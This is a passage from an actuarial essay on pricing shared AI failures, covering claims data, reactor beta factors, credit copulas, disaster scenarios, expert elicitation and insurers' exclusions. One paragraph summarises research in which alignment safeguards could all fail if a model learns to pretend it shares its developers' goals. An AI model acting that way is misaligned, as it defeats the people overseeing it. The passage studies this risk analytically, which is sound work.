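| All | 55 | 113 |
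| Half | 55 | 90 |
| None | 55 | 76 |

With half of the claims linked, the recorded rate of events that hit all ten companies drops from one a year to about one in 1,000 years. The insurer can't detect this error from its average profits, because the expected number of claims is still right. Zeller and Scherer prove that in their model the error never makes the insurer overestimate the average loss in the worst years, but they acknowledge that missing information about dependence could cause errors in either direction in other settings.

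The same error would make an insurer underestimate extreme losses in the example portfolio, where a shock with a frequency of 1% hits half of the 1,000 agents. Suppose the insurer had a record long enough to estimate that frequency, but linked only half of the resulting claims. It would estimate that a shock hits 25% of agents instead of 50%, and treat the remaining claims as own failures. Its estimate of the pairwise correlation would fall from 0.12 to 0.03, and its estimate of the one-in-200-year loss from 508 units to about 263. If it linked no claims, it would estimate that loss at 32 units. The premium for expected losses would be 20 units in all three cases.

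Insurers can more easily link losses to a shared cause when the claims arrive close together, such as 500 in one week. Zeller and Scherer make a similar point with two weaknesses in Microsoft software from 2021. Attacks through Exchange, an email server, were easy to recognise because they hit an estimated 60,000 victims within a few months and the press covered them heavily. Attacks through Print Spooler, a printing service, would be harder to link because the damage can appear in another system after a delay of any length. A faulty AI model that misjudges loan applications would resemble the second case because the losses would surface one by one as borrowers default.

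Allianz's finding shows another way insurers can lose the links between claims. Suppose the 500 claims fall equally into cyber, product liability, crime, and directors' and officers' liability, and each department links all its own claims but none to those in other departments. The insurer then records four events with 125 claims each. If it treats them as independent shocks, each with a frequency of 1%, the one-in-200-year loss is only about 150 units.

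### What a claims record should contain

The missing information often exists. Zeller and Scherer describe how a customer explains what happened by phone, in an email or in a forensic report, and the claims department uses the explanation to decide whether the policy applies. The cause may then never reach the database. A record that an actuary could use for shared AI failures would need at least these fields:

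| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Dates when the failure began, came to light and ended | Finding bursts of failures and measuring their length |
| AI provider, model version and cloud host at the time | Finding what the failed systems had in common |
| Root cause, with an event number used in every line of business | Counting a shared event once, with all its victims |
| Role of AI in the loss | Separating AI failures from fraud or outages that AI made worse |
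| Full loss, and the amount paid after waiting periods, deductibles and limits | Estimating the loss per failure under other policy terms |
| System that passed on the error, and systems that received it | Estimating the spread factor |
| Human checks and backups, and whether they worked | Explaining why some exposed companies had no loss |

Records need separate fields for the provider and the root cause. Two customers of the same provider can have unrelated failures in the same month, and linking their claims by provider alone would overstate the dependence between their losses.

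Claims records also include only the companies that had a loss. To calculate the share of customers affected by a failure, an insurer needs the same provider and version data for customers without a claim, but CSIS observes that insurers cannot see which models their customers run. Collecting this data only when a customer buys the policy would not be enough, because providers replace their models several times a year.

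Allianz is building a system to track AI claims by cause across all lines of business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a shared incident database, a standard classification, and structured forensic reports before insurers settle major claims. According to Zurich research reported by Cueto, a shared weakness may first appear as a pattern across claims, complaints and lawsuits at separate organisations. Each insurer may see only one or two of these, so pooling records would make the pattern easier to detect. CSIS proposes a national database modelled on aviation's reporting system, in which crews can report mistakes confidentially. Anonymous reports about AI would have to keep the provider, version and date so that they could be linked afterwards.

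For now, past events mainly help estimate the share of exposed companies hit and the loss per failure. In the CrowdStrike outage, 42% of exposed large companies were hit, and the loss was about $43 million per company. Both figures come from one kind of fault in one kind of software. Past events reduce the uncertainty about shock frequency very little, because a single event is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of more than 80. Estimating the spread factor would require records of which failure caused which, and none of these sources has them in usable form.

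## Experience borrowed from reactors, credit and natural catastrophes

Too few shared AI failures have been recorded to estimate a shock frequency, so analysts look to fields with longer records. The US nuclear industry has data on shared equipment failures from 1980 onwards, and records of Atlantic hurricanes go back to 1851. A parameter from another field is useful only if AI systems fail together in a similar way, and an insurer can partly check whether they do.

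### Reactors and the beta factor

A reactor has several pumps, valves and emergency generators for the same job, so that it can survive the loss of one. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several fail together for the same reason. The simplest model uses the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that the whole group shares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, gives the formula in its handbook for risk analysts as

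Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where Q is the component's total failure probability. The first term covers failures of that component alone and the second covers failures of the whole group. (Some papers on AI use β for the joint failure rate, which is a different quantity.)

Take two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor of 0.1,

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.11%

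That is 11 times as often, and the shared term accounts for more than 90% of the total. The NRC notes that reactor operators have mostly moved to more detailed models, but that the beta factor may still be useful when information on shared failures is limited.

The NRC's own models use the fraction of failure events in which exactly two components of a redundant group failed, the fraction in which exactly three failed, and so on. For a pair, the fraction in which both failed corresponds to β. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, give an average of 4.7% for this fraction from 1980–1995 data, and between 1.75% and 4.1% in later versions. The 0.1 in the example is therefore high for reactor equipment.

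The fraction varies widely around these averages. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1.1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, but at 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat. The average also depends on which table is used. The 2021 report found that the NRC's software kept using an older average of 4.1% for years after the NRC published a newer one of 2.6%.

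### Moving the reactor figures to AI agents

In the example portfolio with a common shock (π = 1%, s = 50%), the corresponding fraction for a pair of agents is πs²/p, or 0.0025/0.02 = 12.5%. If the insurer knew neither π nor s and borrowed a reactor value of 2.5% instead, it would get πs² = 0.0005 but could not determine how often shocks occur or what share of agents they hit. A shock that hits half the agents once in 500 years fits this value, and so does one that hits a tenth of them once in 20 years. The one-in-200-year loss is about 32 units in the first case and 126 in the second.

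The beta factor avoids this problem by assuming that a shared failure always disables the whole group. That assumption becomes less accurate as groups grow. In reactor data for 1995–2005 that the 2021 report reproduces, 25 of the 80 common-cause events in groups of two disabled both components completely. In groups of eight or more, only 2 of 115 events disabled every component. The remaining events include some in which components were degraded but still working. For a group of 1,000 agents, an insurer should treat the share of agents that a shared failure disables as a separate unknown.

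Some NRC models also took fractions measured within one reactor unit and applied them to similar equipment in neighbouring units on the same site. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved more than one unit. It now recommends multiplying the borrowed fractions by 0.1 (unrelated to the beta factor of 0.1 above) until it has measured better ones. In a separate report, the NRC warns that such overestimates could affect regulatory decisions.

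For AI agents, the error could easily go the other way. Two companies that use the same hosted model run the same software at the same moment, whereas two pumps of the same design sit in different rooms and wear at different rates. In the coding experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 18 of the 21 programs that ever failed shared one mistake. This is a share of failing programs rather than of failures, so it is not a beta factor, but it suggests that 2.5% is low for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software in reactor control systems and stresses the need to identify features specific to software.

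When one digital fault disables several pieces of equipment, Ma and colleagues advise analysts to model the connection explicitly instead of estimating it as a fraction, as a beta factor does. Insurers should treat provider outages the same way, by listing which customers depend on which provider. A beta factor is a better fit for the remaining shared failures, such as those caused by weaknesses that rival models happen to have in common.

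Reactor data are also becoming scarce. Recorded common-cause failures fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues count the decline among the biggest problems for future estimates.

### Layers of AI safeguards

AI developers also rely on redundancy, which they often call "defence in depth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

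A beta factor fills in the middle of that range. The table uses the same 10% failure rate.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

With β = 0.1, the second safeguard helps a lot and the third helps somewhat, but the fourth through tenth together reduce the probability of failure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Estimating β to within a factor of two would therefore be far more useful than knowing whether a system has five safeguards or ten.

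Dung and Mai examine which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended, but they do not estimate β. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a shared training process. Two other techniques complement each other better. One has AI systems debate in front of a judge, and the other changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

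The analysis is theoretical and, by its own description, exploratory. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is. Two techniques could therefore share six rare weaknesses and still fail mostly independently, if the seventh weakness caused most failures and affected only one of them. The paper also deals with catastrophic harm from highly capable systems, so an insurer can't apply the results directly to a spending limit on a purchasing agent.

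Dung and Mai's advice to favour techniques with different weaknesses, even if they fail more often, does carry over. If a company has one filter that fails 1% of the time, adding an equally good second filter with β = 0.1 gives a joint failure rate of 0.11%. Adding an independent check that fails 5% of the time instead gives a joint failure rate of 0.05%. The similar filter would be the better choice if the independent check failed more than about 11% of the time.

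Insurers also have reason to care about weaknesses that customers share. If hundreds of customers buy the same two filters, a forged document that passes both at one company will probably pass both at the others. The filters make each customer safer on an ordinary day, but they may do little to reduce the share of customers hit in a common shock.

### One correlation for a whole pool of loans

Credit markets are a cautionary example of an industry relying on a borrowed dependence parameter. In the early 2000s, banks pooled loans and bonds and sold exposure to the pool's losses in slices called tranches. Buyers of the riskiest tranche took the first losses, while buyers of the safest lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted. The price of each tranche therefore depended on how strongly defaults were correlated.

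In 2000 David Li, an analyst with actuarial training, proposed a Gaussian copula for the times at which borrowers default, drawing on actuarial work on the linked lifetimes of married couples. Traders soon adopted the one-factor version described earlier, usually with the same correlation for every pair of borrowers. Joint defaults were too rare to measure directly, so analysts commonly estimated correlations from movements in share prices. They commonly took default probabilities from the prices of credit protection, which had traded for only a few years. For mortgages, they relied on records from decades in which US house prices had hardly ever fallen nationwide.

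Small changes in these inputs had large effects. Take a very large pool and a slice that loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default:

| Average default rate | Latent correlation | Chance that the slice loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 15% |

Market prices showed well before 2008 that one correlation was not enough to describe a pool. Once standard slices of large corporate pools traded regularly, anyone could calculate which correlation would make the formula match each slice's price. All slices of one pool should have given the same correlation, but the second-riskiest slice typically gave a lower one than the slices on either side. Traders kept using the formula with a different correlation for each slice, so it no longer described the pool consistently. In May 2005, rating agencies downgraded General Motors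 and Ford to junk status, the correlation implied by the riskiest slices dropped suddenly, and investors who had used the formula to hedge lost money.

Then US house prices fell nationwide, and in 2007 and 2008 many top-rated slices of mortgage pools lost most of their value. The insurer AIG had sold protection on such slices and needed a government rescue in September 2008. The formula also failed in corporate credit. Traders usually assumed that lenders would recover 40% of a defaulted loan, so in their models a pool could never lose more than 60% of its value, but in 2008 investors were paying for protection against losses beyond that point. Modellers responded by letting recoveries fall in bad years. An insurer makes the same mistake as those traders if it assumes that the loss per failure stays fixed in a common shock.

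The choices of the formula's users probably did more harm in the crisis than the formula itself, which some accounts blamed. In the table above, every row uses the same Gaussian copula, and doubling the default rate raises the risk more than tripling the correlation does. Mortgage lenders had relaxed their standards, so the old default rates no longer applied. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who built and used these models at banks, and found that many knew the formula's faults but kept it, partly because it gave traders a common way to quote prices and book profits. AIG's immediate problem was demands for collateral as market prices fell, which a model of eventual defaults does not predict, whichever copula it uses.

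This defence is convincing for mortgages, but the Gaussian copula still tends to understate how often a large group fails together.

There is also little reason to borrow correlations from credit risk. Basel II's minimum latent correlation of 0.12 would give the example portfolio a one-in-200-year loss of about 110 units, while the 0.55 that Turkmen and colleagues measured between AI models would give about 415. Neither correlation measures how insured agents fail together over a year, and the choice between them changes the insurer's capital more than fourfold.

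### Storms, cyberattacks and a failing model

Insurers price hurricane risk with catastrophe models, which combine a catalogue of simulated storms and their yearly probabilities, curves that relate wind speed to damage, and the terms of each policy. Researchers disagree about how far this approach suits AI. Zhu calls cyber insurance "the closest mature analogue" because it also involves sparse data and shared suppliers, and insurers built it from scenarios and accumulation limits before they had long claims records. Leung and colleagues object that a failing foundation model has "no exogenous trigger and no obvious severity scale", whereas a storm comes from outside the insured system and has a measurable strength.

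The objection about triggers seems too strong. An insurer mainly needs a trigger that its customers cannot control, and Leung and colleagues themselves say that customers do not control their model provider's behaviour. Some provider failures also have a precise start, as the CrowdStrike update did, though others are gradual, such as when a model slowly gets worse at judging loan applications.

A bigger difference is that the frequency of AI failures can change quickly. A century of hurricane records still gives some guidance about next year, even as the climate changes. AI providers replace their models several times a year, change how they test them, and try to remove the cause of each failure. A hurricane also hits a limited area, so a reinsurer can spread its risk between Florida and Japan, but a faulty model release can reach customers in both places on the same day.

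Leung and colleagues' argument about severity holds for wrong outputs but is weaker for outages. Insurers can measure an outage by its length and the share of requests that fail, and cyber policies already count its hours. When a model starts giving bad advice, insurers have no measure equivalent to wind speed for a storm. They could multiply the rise in the AI error rate by the number of affected decisions, but 10,000 wrong product descriptions might cost less than one wrong payment. Leung and colleagues see the same problem in catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers when a specified event occurs. An outage or a withdrawn model could serve as the trigger, but the payout might have little relation to insured losses. Leung and colleagues say such bonds do not yet exist for AI because there is no accepted trigger.

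Zhu's comparison is more useful for choosing methods than for supplying numbers. Cyber and AI insurers both need to know which customers share a supplier, and both can run scenarios in which that supplier fails. But cyber insurance has had too few events like the CrowdStrike outage to estimate how often they occur, so it is not mature in the respect that matters most here.

Claim costs from existing insurance lines apply only partly to AI failures. Zhu recommends calibrating severity with claims from cyber, product liability and other lines, but notes that AI agents can cause large losses without a security breach. The cost of a day without a working system may carry over from cyber claims, but the cost of notifying people about stolen data is little help in estimating losses from an agent that orders the wrong goods.

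### When a borrowed parameter is good enough

An insurer could ask five things of a parameter from another field before basing capital on it:

- It should measure the same quantity for the same kind of group. A fraction for pairs of pumps is not a share hit among 1,000 agents, and a correlation between test answers is not one between yearly losses.
- The failures should be linked in a similar way. Data on worn pumps are a poor guide to identical copies of a model, and an insurer should map known links to a provider directly.
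- The original record should include bad years. Decades of rising house prices contained almost no information about a nationwide fall.
- The parameter should pass a test on data that did not go into it. Prices for different slices of the same pool provided such a test in credit, and tests of shared mistakes can provide part of one for AI.
- The capital figure should survive a plausible error in the parameter. The NRC tells analysts to treat its correction for neighbouring reactors as a key uncertainty and to repeat the calculation with other values.

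No parameter in this section meets all five. The most useful borrowed evidence concerns the share hit and the loss per failure. Reactor data show that shared failures seldom disable every member of a large group, and cyber claims can help estimate the cost of downtime. Beta factors constrain the shock frequency only in combination with the share hit, and none of the three fields supplies a frequency that an AI insurer could use without adjustment. The three fields also give no usable value for the spread factor, because their fractions and correlations describe failures that occur together without showing whether one caused another.

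## Expert judgement, disaster scenarios and insurers' terms

Claims, laboratory tests and parameters from other fields leave the shock frequency largely uncertain, so an insurer has to ask experts to estimate it. It first needs to describe the event to them. A disaster scenario is a description of one shared failure, detailed enough to calculate the failure's cost.

### How to build a scenario

The analyst first chooses a trigger. CyberCube breaks an event that hits many policies into four components: an attacker, the attacker's methods, a technology that many companies depend on, and the impacts. *AI Catastrophe Risk: Machine State of Mind*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, applies this scheme to AI. Some AI triggers need no attacker, and some of those need no fault. In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after three days on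 sale. The model returned on 1 July. An insurer that used a withdrawal as its trigger would have to check whether its policies cover losses from a government order.

The analyst then finds the policies that depend on the affected provider or model. This is hard because an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. Laux and colleagues think questionnaires help only partly, since companies change their use of AI so fast that even honest answers are soon wrong. Some policyholders also depend on the provider or model indirectly, through their suppliers. The AI supply chain in the CyberCube report has eight layers, from the machines that make chips to the applications that businesses use. A failure near the start of the chain could reach more policies, but Laux and colleagues expect accumulation to come mostly from the layers closest to customers.

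The share of customers hit and the loss per failure come next, and both depend on each customer's spending limits, human checks and backups. The yearly probability of the event comes last, and an analyst can calculate the event's cost without it.

### A faulty release, worked through

In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, each agent has a 2% chance a year of an ordinary failure that costs one unit. The shock is in addition to these ordinary failures.

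| Step | Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A provider's new model version makes agents pay some invoices twice | Chosen for the example |
| Dependent policies | 300 of 1,000 | Close to the 27% per provider estimated earlier |
| Share hit | 40% | Borrowed from the CrowdStrike outage, for want of anything closer |
| Loss per failure | 2 units | Guess: double the usual cost, because help is scarce |
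| Yearly probability | 1% | Guess |

The release causes 300 × 40% = 120 failures, which cost 240 units. Ordinary failures add about 18 units that year, so the one-in-200-year loss is about 258. Changing one assumption at a time gives these approximate results:

| Change | Failures from the shock | Expected yearly cost of the shock | One-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 2.4 | 258 |
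| Market share doubled to 60% | 240 | 4.8 | 495 |
| Share hit doubled to 80% | 240 | 4.8 | 495 |
| Market share and share hit both doubled | 480 | 9.6 | 970 |
| Yearly probability doubled to 2% | 120 | 4.8 | 269 |
| Yearly probability cut to 0.4% | 120 | 1.0 | 35 |

Doubling a provider's market share has the same effect as doubling the share hit when the insurer looks at that provider alone, but not when it looks at the whole portfolio. Suppose three providers each serve 300 of the companies, and each has an independent 1% chance of such a release. The expected cost is 7.2 units a year. If one provider wins all the customers of another, its market share doubles but the expected cost stays at 7.2, because the other provider's faulty releases no longer affect any insured company. If the share hit doubles at all three, the expected cost doubles to 14.4. Concentration makes bad years more expensive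 without raising the average, so an insurer that tracks only its average claims wouldn't notice it.

In the last row, the one-in-200-year loss collapses because the probability has fallen below 0.5%, as it did in the earlier portfolio.

### What the industry reports contain

The CyberCube report covers the first two steps best. Laux and colleagues sort AI events into six families: legal exposure from a model's design, bad output that a person acts on, bad decisions by the AI itself, physical harm, attacks that exploit AI, and failures in the AI supply chain. They consider the supply chain family among the most systemic, since one event could affect every user of a model at once. This sets only an upper limit on the share of users affected. The report gives no modelled probability, share affected or portfolio loss for any family.

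It does list real cases with dollar amounts, such as a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash and about $25.6 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake video call. These are single-company losses large enough to make the news, so using them would overstate the loss per failure. In another case, an attacker used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries. To calculate the share of targeted firewalls that were breached, an analyst would need to know how many the attacker tried.

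Reinsurers and brokers have published similar warnings. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re expects flaws in widely used models to cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries, and considers this accumulation hard to model with existing methods. Bolivar gives no loss figures but does describe one factor that affects severity. Contracts often limit what an AI vendor owes its customers, so an insurer that pays 120 claims may recover little from the provider that caused them.

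In a November warning that Visavadia reported, Aon identified failures at major technology providers as a trigger for shared losses. Aon's Kevin Kalinich had earlier told the *Financial Times* that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but cannot easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a provider's mistake (quoted by Leung and colleagues). This is an informed opinion about which losses insurers should fear, but it includes no probability.

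AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four scenarios in September: payment fraud with a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the companies didn't specify which policy would pay in each case. Only the outage is inherently a shared event, although a defective output could become one if many customers received it.

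Zhu's framework is the closest to a procedure. It has five layers:

1. an inventory of what each customer's AI does and what it may change
2. an assessment of controls, such as approval steps and the ability to undo actions
3. a library of loss events
4. severity estimates from similar claims
5. a map of shared providers, models and regions.

The event library supplies triggers, the inventory and the map identify dependent policies, the controls help estimate the share of those policies hit, and similar claims help estimate the loss per failure. None of these layers sets the yearly probability of an event. Zhu recommends the approach of European insurance regulators, who test insurers against extreme but plausible events. An insurer can run such a test without estimating how likely the event is. The result shows whether the insurer would survive, but it isn't enough to set a premium, which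 also depends on that likelihood.

### The Zurich and St. Gallen interviews

The study by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen gathered opinions more systematically, through interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. According to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), failures could spread across entire industries because AI systems that seem independent can share weaknesses.

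Cueto describes two ways the study predicts losses will spread. Concentration means many companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means separate systems fail alike because they use similar data, design or decision logic, even if they have no provider in common. The difference affects how an analyst counts dependent policies. In the faulty release scenario, a good supplier list would identify the 300 exposed companies. If the trigger were a forged invoice that deceives rival models, a supplier list would not help. The analyst would have to start from all 1,000 companies and estimate the share affected by testing whether the models make the same mistakes.

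The researchers also sorted risks into four zones, by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread:

| Zone | Risks | Where it leaves the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover | Ordinary pricing |
| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once | Scenarios like the one above |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability | Severity in doubt, since nobody knows who pays |
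| 4 | Systemic risks whose causes and scale can hardly be determined in advance | No basis for a probability |

The right-hand column is an actuarial interpretation of the zones. Risks can move between zones as companies adopt more AI or get better at recovering from failures, so a classification from 2026 may soon be out of date.

Of the 50 people interviewed, 36 work for one insurer and presumably read the same internal papers. If an insurer asked those 36 to estimate a shock frequency and their errors had an average correlation of 0.3, the average of their estimates would be only about as reliable as that of three independent experts. The interviews seem better suited to finding out how losses might spread than to estimating frequency, because one person with an unusual idea can add something the other 49 missed.

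Cueto also mentions research by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, in which Fortune 100 companies reported 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019, mainly because of AI and supply chains. Companies may be more connected, or they may be listing connections more thoroughly. The number of links also doesn't show how often failures spread through them.

### Weighting experts by test questions

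Structured elicitation methods are procedures for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Experts answer both the questions of interest and test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low value, a middle value and a high value. They think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

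If an expert's ranges are right, the true answers should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Call these fractions pᵢ and the fractions actually observed sᵢ. With N test questions, the analyst calculates

2N · Σ sᵢ·ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

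With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have two true answers fall outside their ranges, one on each side. If six fall outside, split evenly, the calibration score is about 0.10. If ten fall outside, it is about 0.00014. The overconfident expert gets some credit for narrow ranges, but far too little to offset the low calibration score, and effectively drops out of the average. This is a large improvement on counting every opinion equally when some experts are badly overconfident.

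Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. The gain came from precision, as weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as simple averages but somewhat less well calibrated. An insurer setting capital may therefore prefer the simple average, because setting the top of the range too low is more dangerous than setting it too high.

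For AI failures, test questions could cover how long the worst outage at a given provider will last next quarter, or what fraction of customers' agents will stop during it. Good answers would be a reason to trust an expert's estimate of the fraction that would stop in a larger outage, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of how often a once-in-a-century event occurs.

### Paying experts to be honest

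Cooke's method assumes that experts try to give their real opinions. AI developers may not do so if a high estimate would cost them money. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the US government indemnify AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge a fee for each large training run. A yearly survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would provide the risk estimates used to set the fee. Trout compares this with the American nuclear programme, where the fee depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely.

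The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns

ln(fraction who gave it / fraction predicted to give it)

where the prediction is a geometric average over respondents, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of experts put the shock frequency above 1% a year, but the group had predicted 15%. Those experts earn ln 2, or 0.69. The other 70% earn ln(70/85), or −0.19. The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who sincerely believes the frequency is high will expect more agreement than the rest of the group does, and so will expect the sincere answer to be surprisingly common.

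Respondents do best by answering honestly only if they expect most others to do the same. Trout therefore wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents, and would fine collusion. Each developer's fee could also be calculated without its own estimate. Developers could still lower everyone's fees by agreeing to report low risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, because that would raise its competitors' fees.

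Trout acknowledges that the method needs more tests. In the experiments he cites, Ray Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People paid by the rule claimed to recognise fewer of these, even when they had another reason to exaggerate. This is decent evidence that the rule discourages bluffing, but people know whether they recognise a brand, and nobody has that kind of private knowledge of a shock frequency. The rule is attractive for rare events because it pays people without waiting for a disaster. But since the payments don't depend on what happens, they can't show whether a group is well informed or sincerely wrong.

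### Why forecasts of rare shocks are hard to score

Suppose that, of the two experts from earlier, the one who put the shock frequency at 1% is right and the one who put it at 0.4% is wrong. The next three years will probably pass without a shock, and the expert who said 0.4% would then have the better score under any sensible rule. A forecaster who said zero would have a perfect score. Under a logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, that forecaster would receive an infinite penalty after a shock, but a shock could take a century to occur. On average, it would take about 940 years of data for the record to favour the correct expert by 20 to 1.

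Analysts can partly get around this by asking the same experts about many unrelated rare events. If an expert gives each of a hundred events a 1% yearly probability, about one should happen each year, so a decade of results could reveal that the expert's "1%" usually means 5%. Analysts can also split the shock into more common steps, such as how many releases a provider withdraws each year, how many of those reached customers first, and how many of those caused losses. They can then score the experts on each step. The product of the steps is still unverified, because the worst releases may pass every check for the same reason, just as redundant safeguards can fail together.

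With so little feedback, an insurer would be wise to calculate capital separately for each expert before averaging. If half the experts' estimates are below 0.5% and half are above, the average hides the most important disagreement.

### What insurers' terms reveal

Insurers also express a judgement in the contracts they offer, and unlike survey respondents, they lose money if they are wrong. The Zurich and St. Gallen study treats rising premiums, lower limits, new exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

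Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for professional liability and for directors' and officers' cover. Leung and colleagues counted 39 of their 55 threats as excluded under Berkley's wording and three under Verisk's, although a literal reading of Verisk's could exclude many more. By contrast, Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Hinton reports that exclusions are spreading faster outside cyber insurance than within it.

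If exclusions followed from a shared view of how often AI fails, insurers with access to the same public evidence should not diverge like this. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compares advertised cover with 3,054 public AI incidents and finds little relation between them. Seven products advertise cover for model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three do for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. (Drift rarely makes the news, so its true count is surely above zero.)

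Even a price that reflected an insurer's true beliefs would be a poor guide to the shock frequency. In the original shock portfolio, with a 10% return on capital, an insurer that believes the frequency is 1% would charge about 68.8 units, and one that believes it is 0.6% would charge about 67.3. The premiums are close because most of each is the return on capital, and the capital is nearly the same in both cases. Terms are a better guide to how much an insurer thinks it could lose.

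Zhu, for example, recommends separate limits for AI so that AI claims cannot use up the cover meant for ordinary cyberattacks. The insurers Chaucer and Armilla already sell a combined product with its own AI limit and agreed rules for dividing a loss between policies. In the faulty release scenario, a limit of one unit per customer would cut the insurer's loss from 240 units to 120. The same number of customers would claim, and they would bear the other 120 units themselves.

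The use of quota-share reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and claims, suggests uncertainty about extreme losses. A 50% quota share cuts the insurer's one-in-200-year loss from 258 units to 129, and the two companies can agree on the split without agreeing on how often shocks occur. A reinsurer that instead pays everything above 100 units would pay about 158 units in a shock year. The CrowdStrike record puts the yearly chance of a shock between 0.3% and 22%, so this reinsurer's expected yearly cost is between 0.5 and 35 units. Zhu recommends quota shares for the early years of AI insurance, together with cover for a bad year's total claims, and notes that cyber reinsurance still relies heavily on quota shares.

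Some insurers want the state to cover the largest losses. The Zurich and St. Gallen study suggests that such losses may need public-private schemes like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and expect a government backstop to form last, after promises of compensation from AI providers, the use of several providers, mutual insurance, reinsurance pools and catastrophe bonds. They think no government is likely to act before a large shared AI loss occurs. Trout argues that governments already carry the risk, because they cannot credibly promise to let an important industry fail. Both arguments concern how large the loss could be. A call for a backstop is also a request for taxpayers to bear the loss, so it is weak evidence that the loss is likely.

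### Competition and legal doubt

An insurer may offer generous terms because its rivals do. Leung and colleagues find that specialist agencies such as Armilla and AIUC dominate the market for explicit AI cover. These agencies write policies on behalf of insurers that carry the risk. If they earn commission on sales, they have less reason than those insurers to turn down business. A large insurer with a profitable cyber business could also prefer to clarify its wording rather than drive customers away over losses that have yet to appear.

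Clarified wording may also cover less than it seems to. According to Hinton, Beazley's wording addresses attacks that use AI. An insurer can cover such attacks confidently, as a faster version of familiar crime, and still be very worried about a provider's model failing for all its customers.

Insurers can also exclude losses because they worry about disputes in court. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over cyber, professional liability and third-party claims. If an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong company, lawyers could argue over whether the cause was a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime. An insurer that never charged for such a loss in its general liability policies might exclude it to avoid that argument, even if it expects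 such losses to be rare.

The price of buying back excluded cover would be better evidence than the exclusion itself. If an insurer sold the same policy with and without cover for provider failures, the difference in price would show what it charges for the shared event. Changes in one insurer's terms over time would also help, particularly if it tightened them only for customers of one provider.

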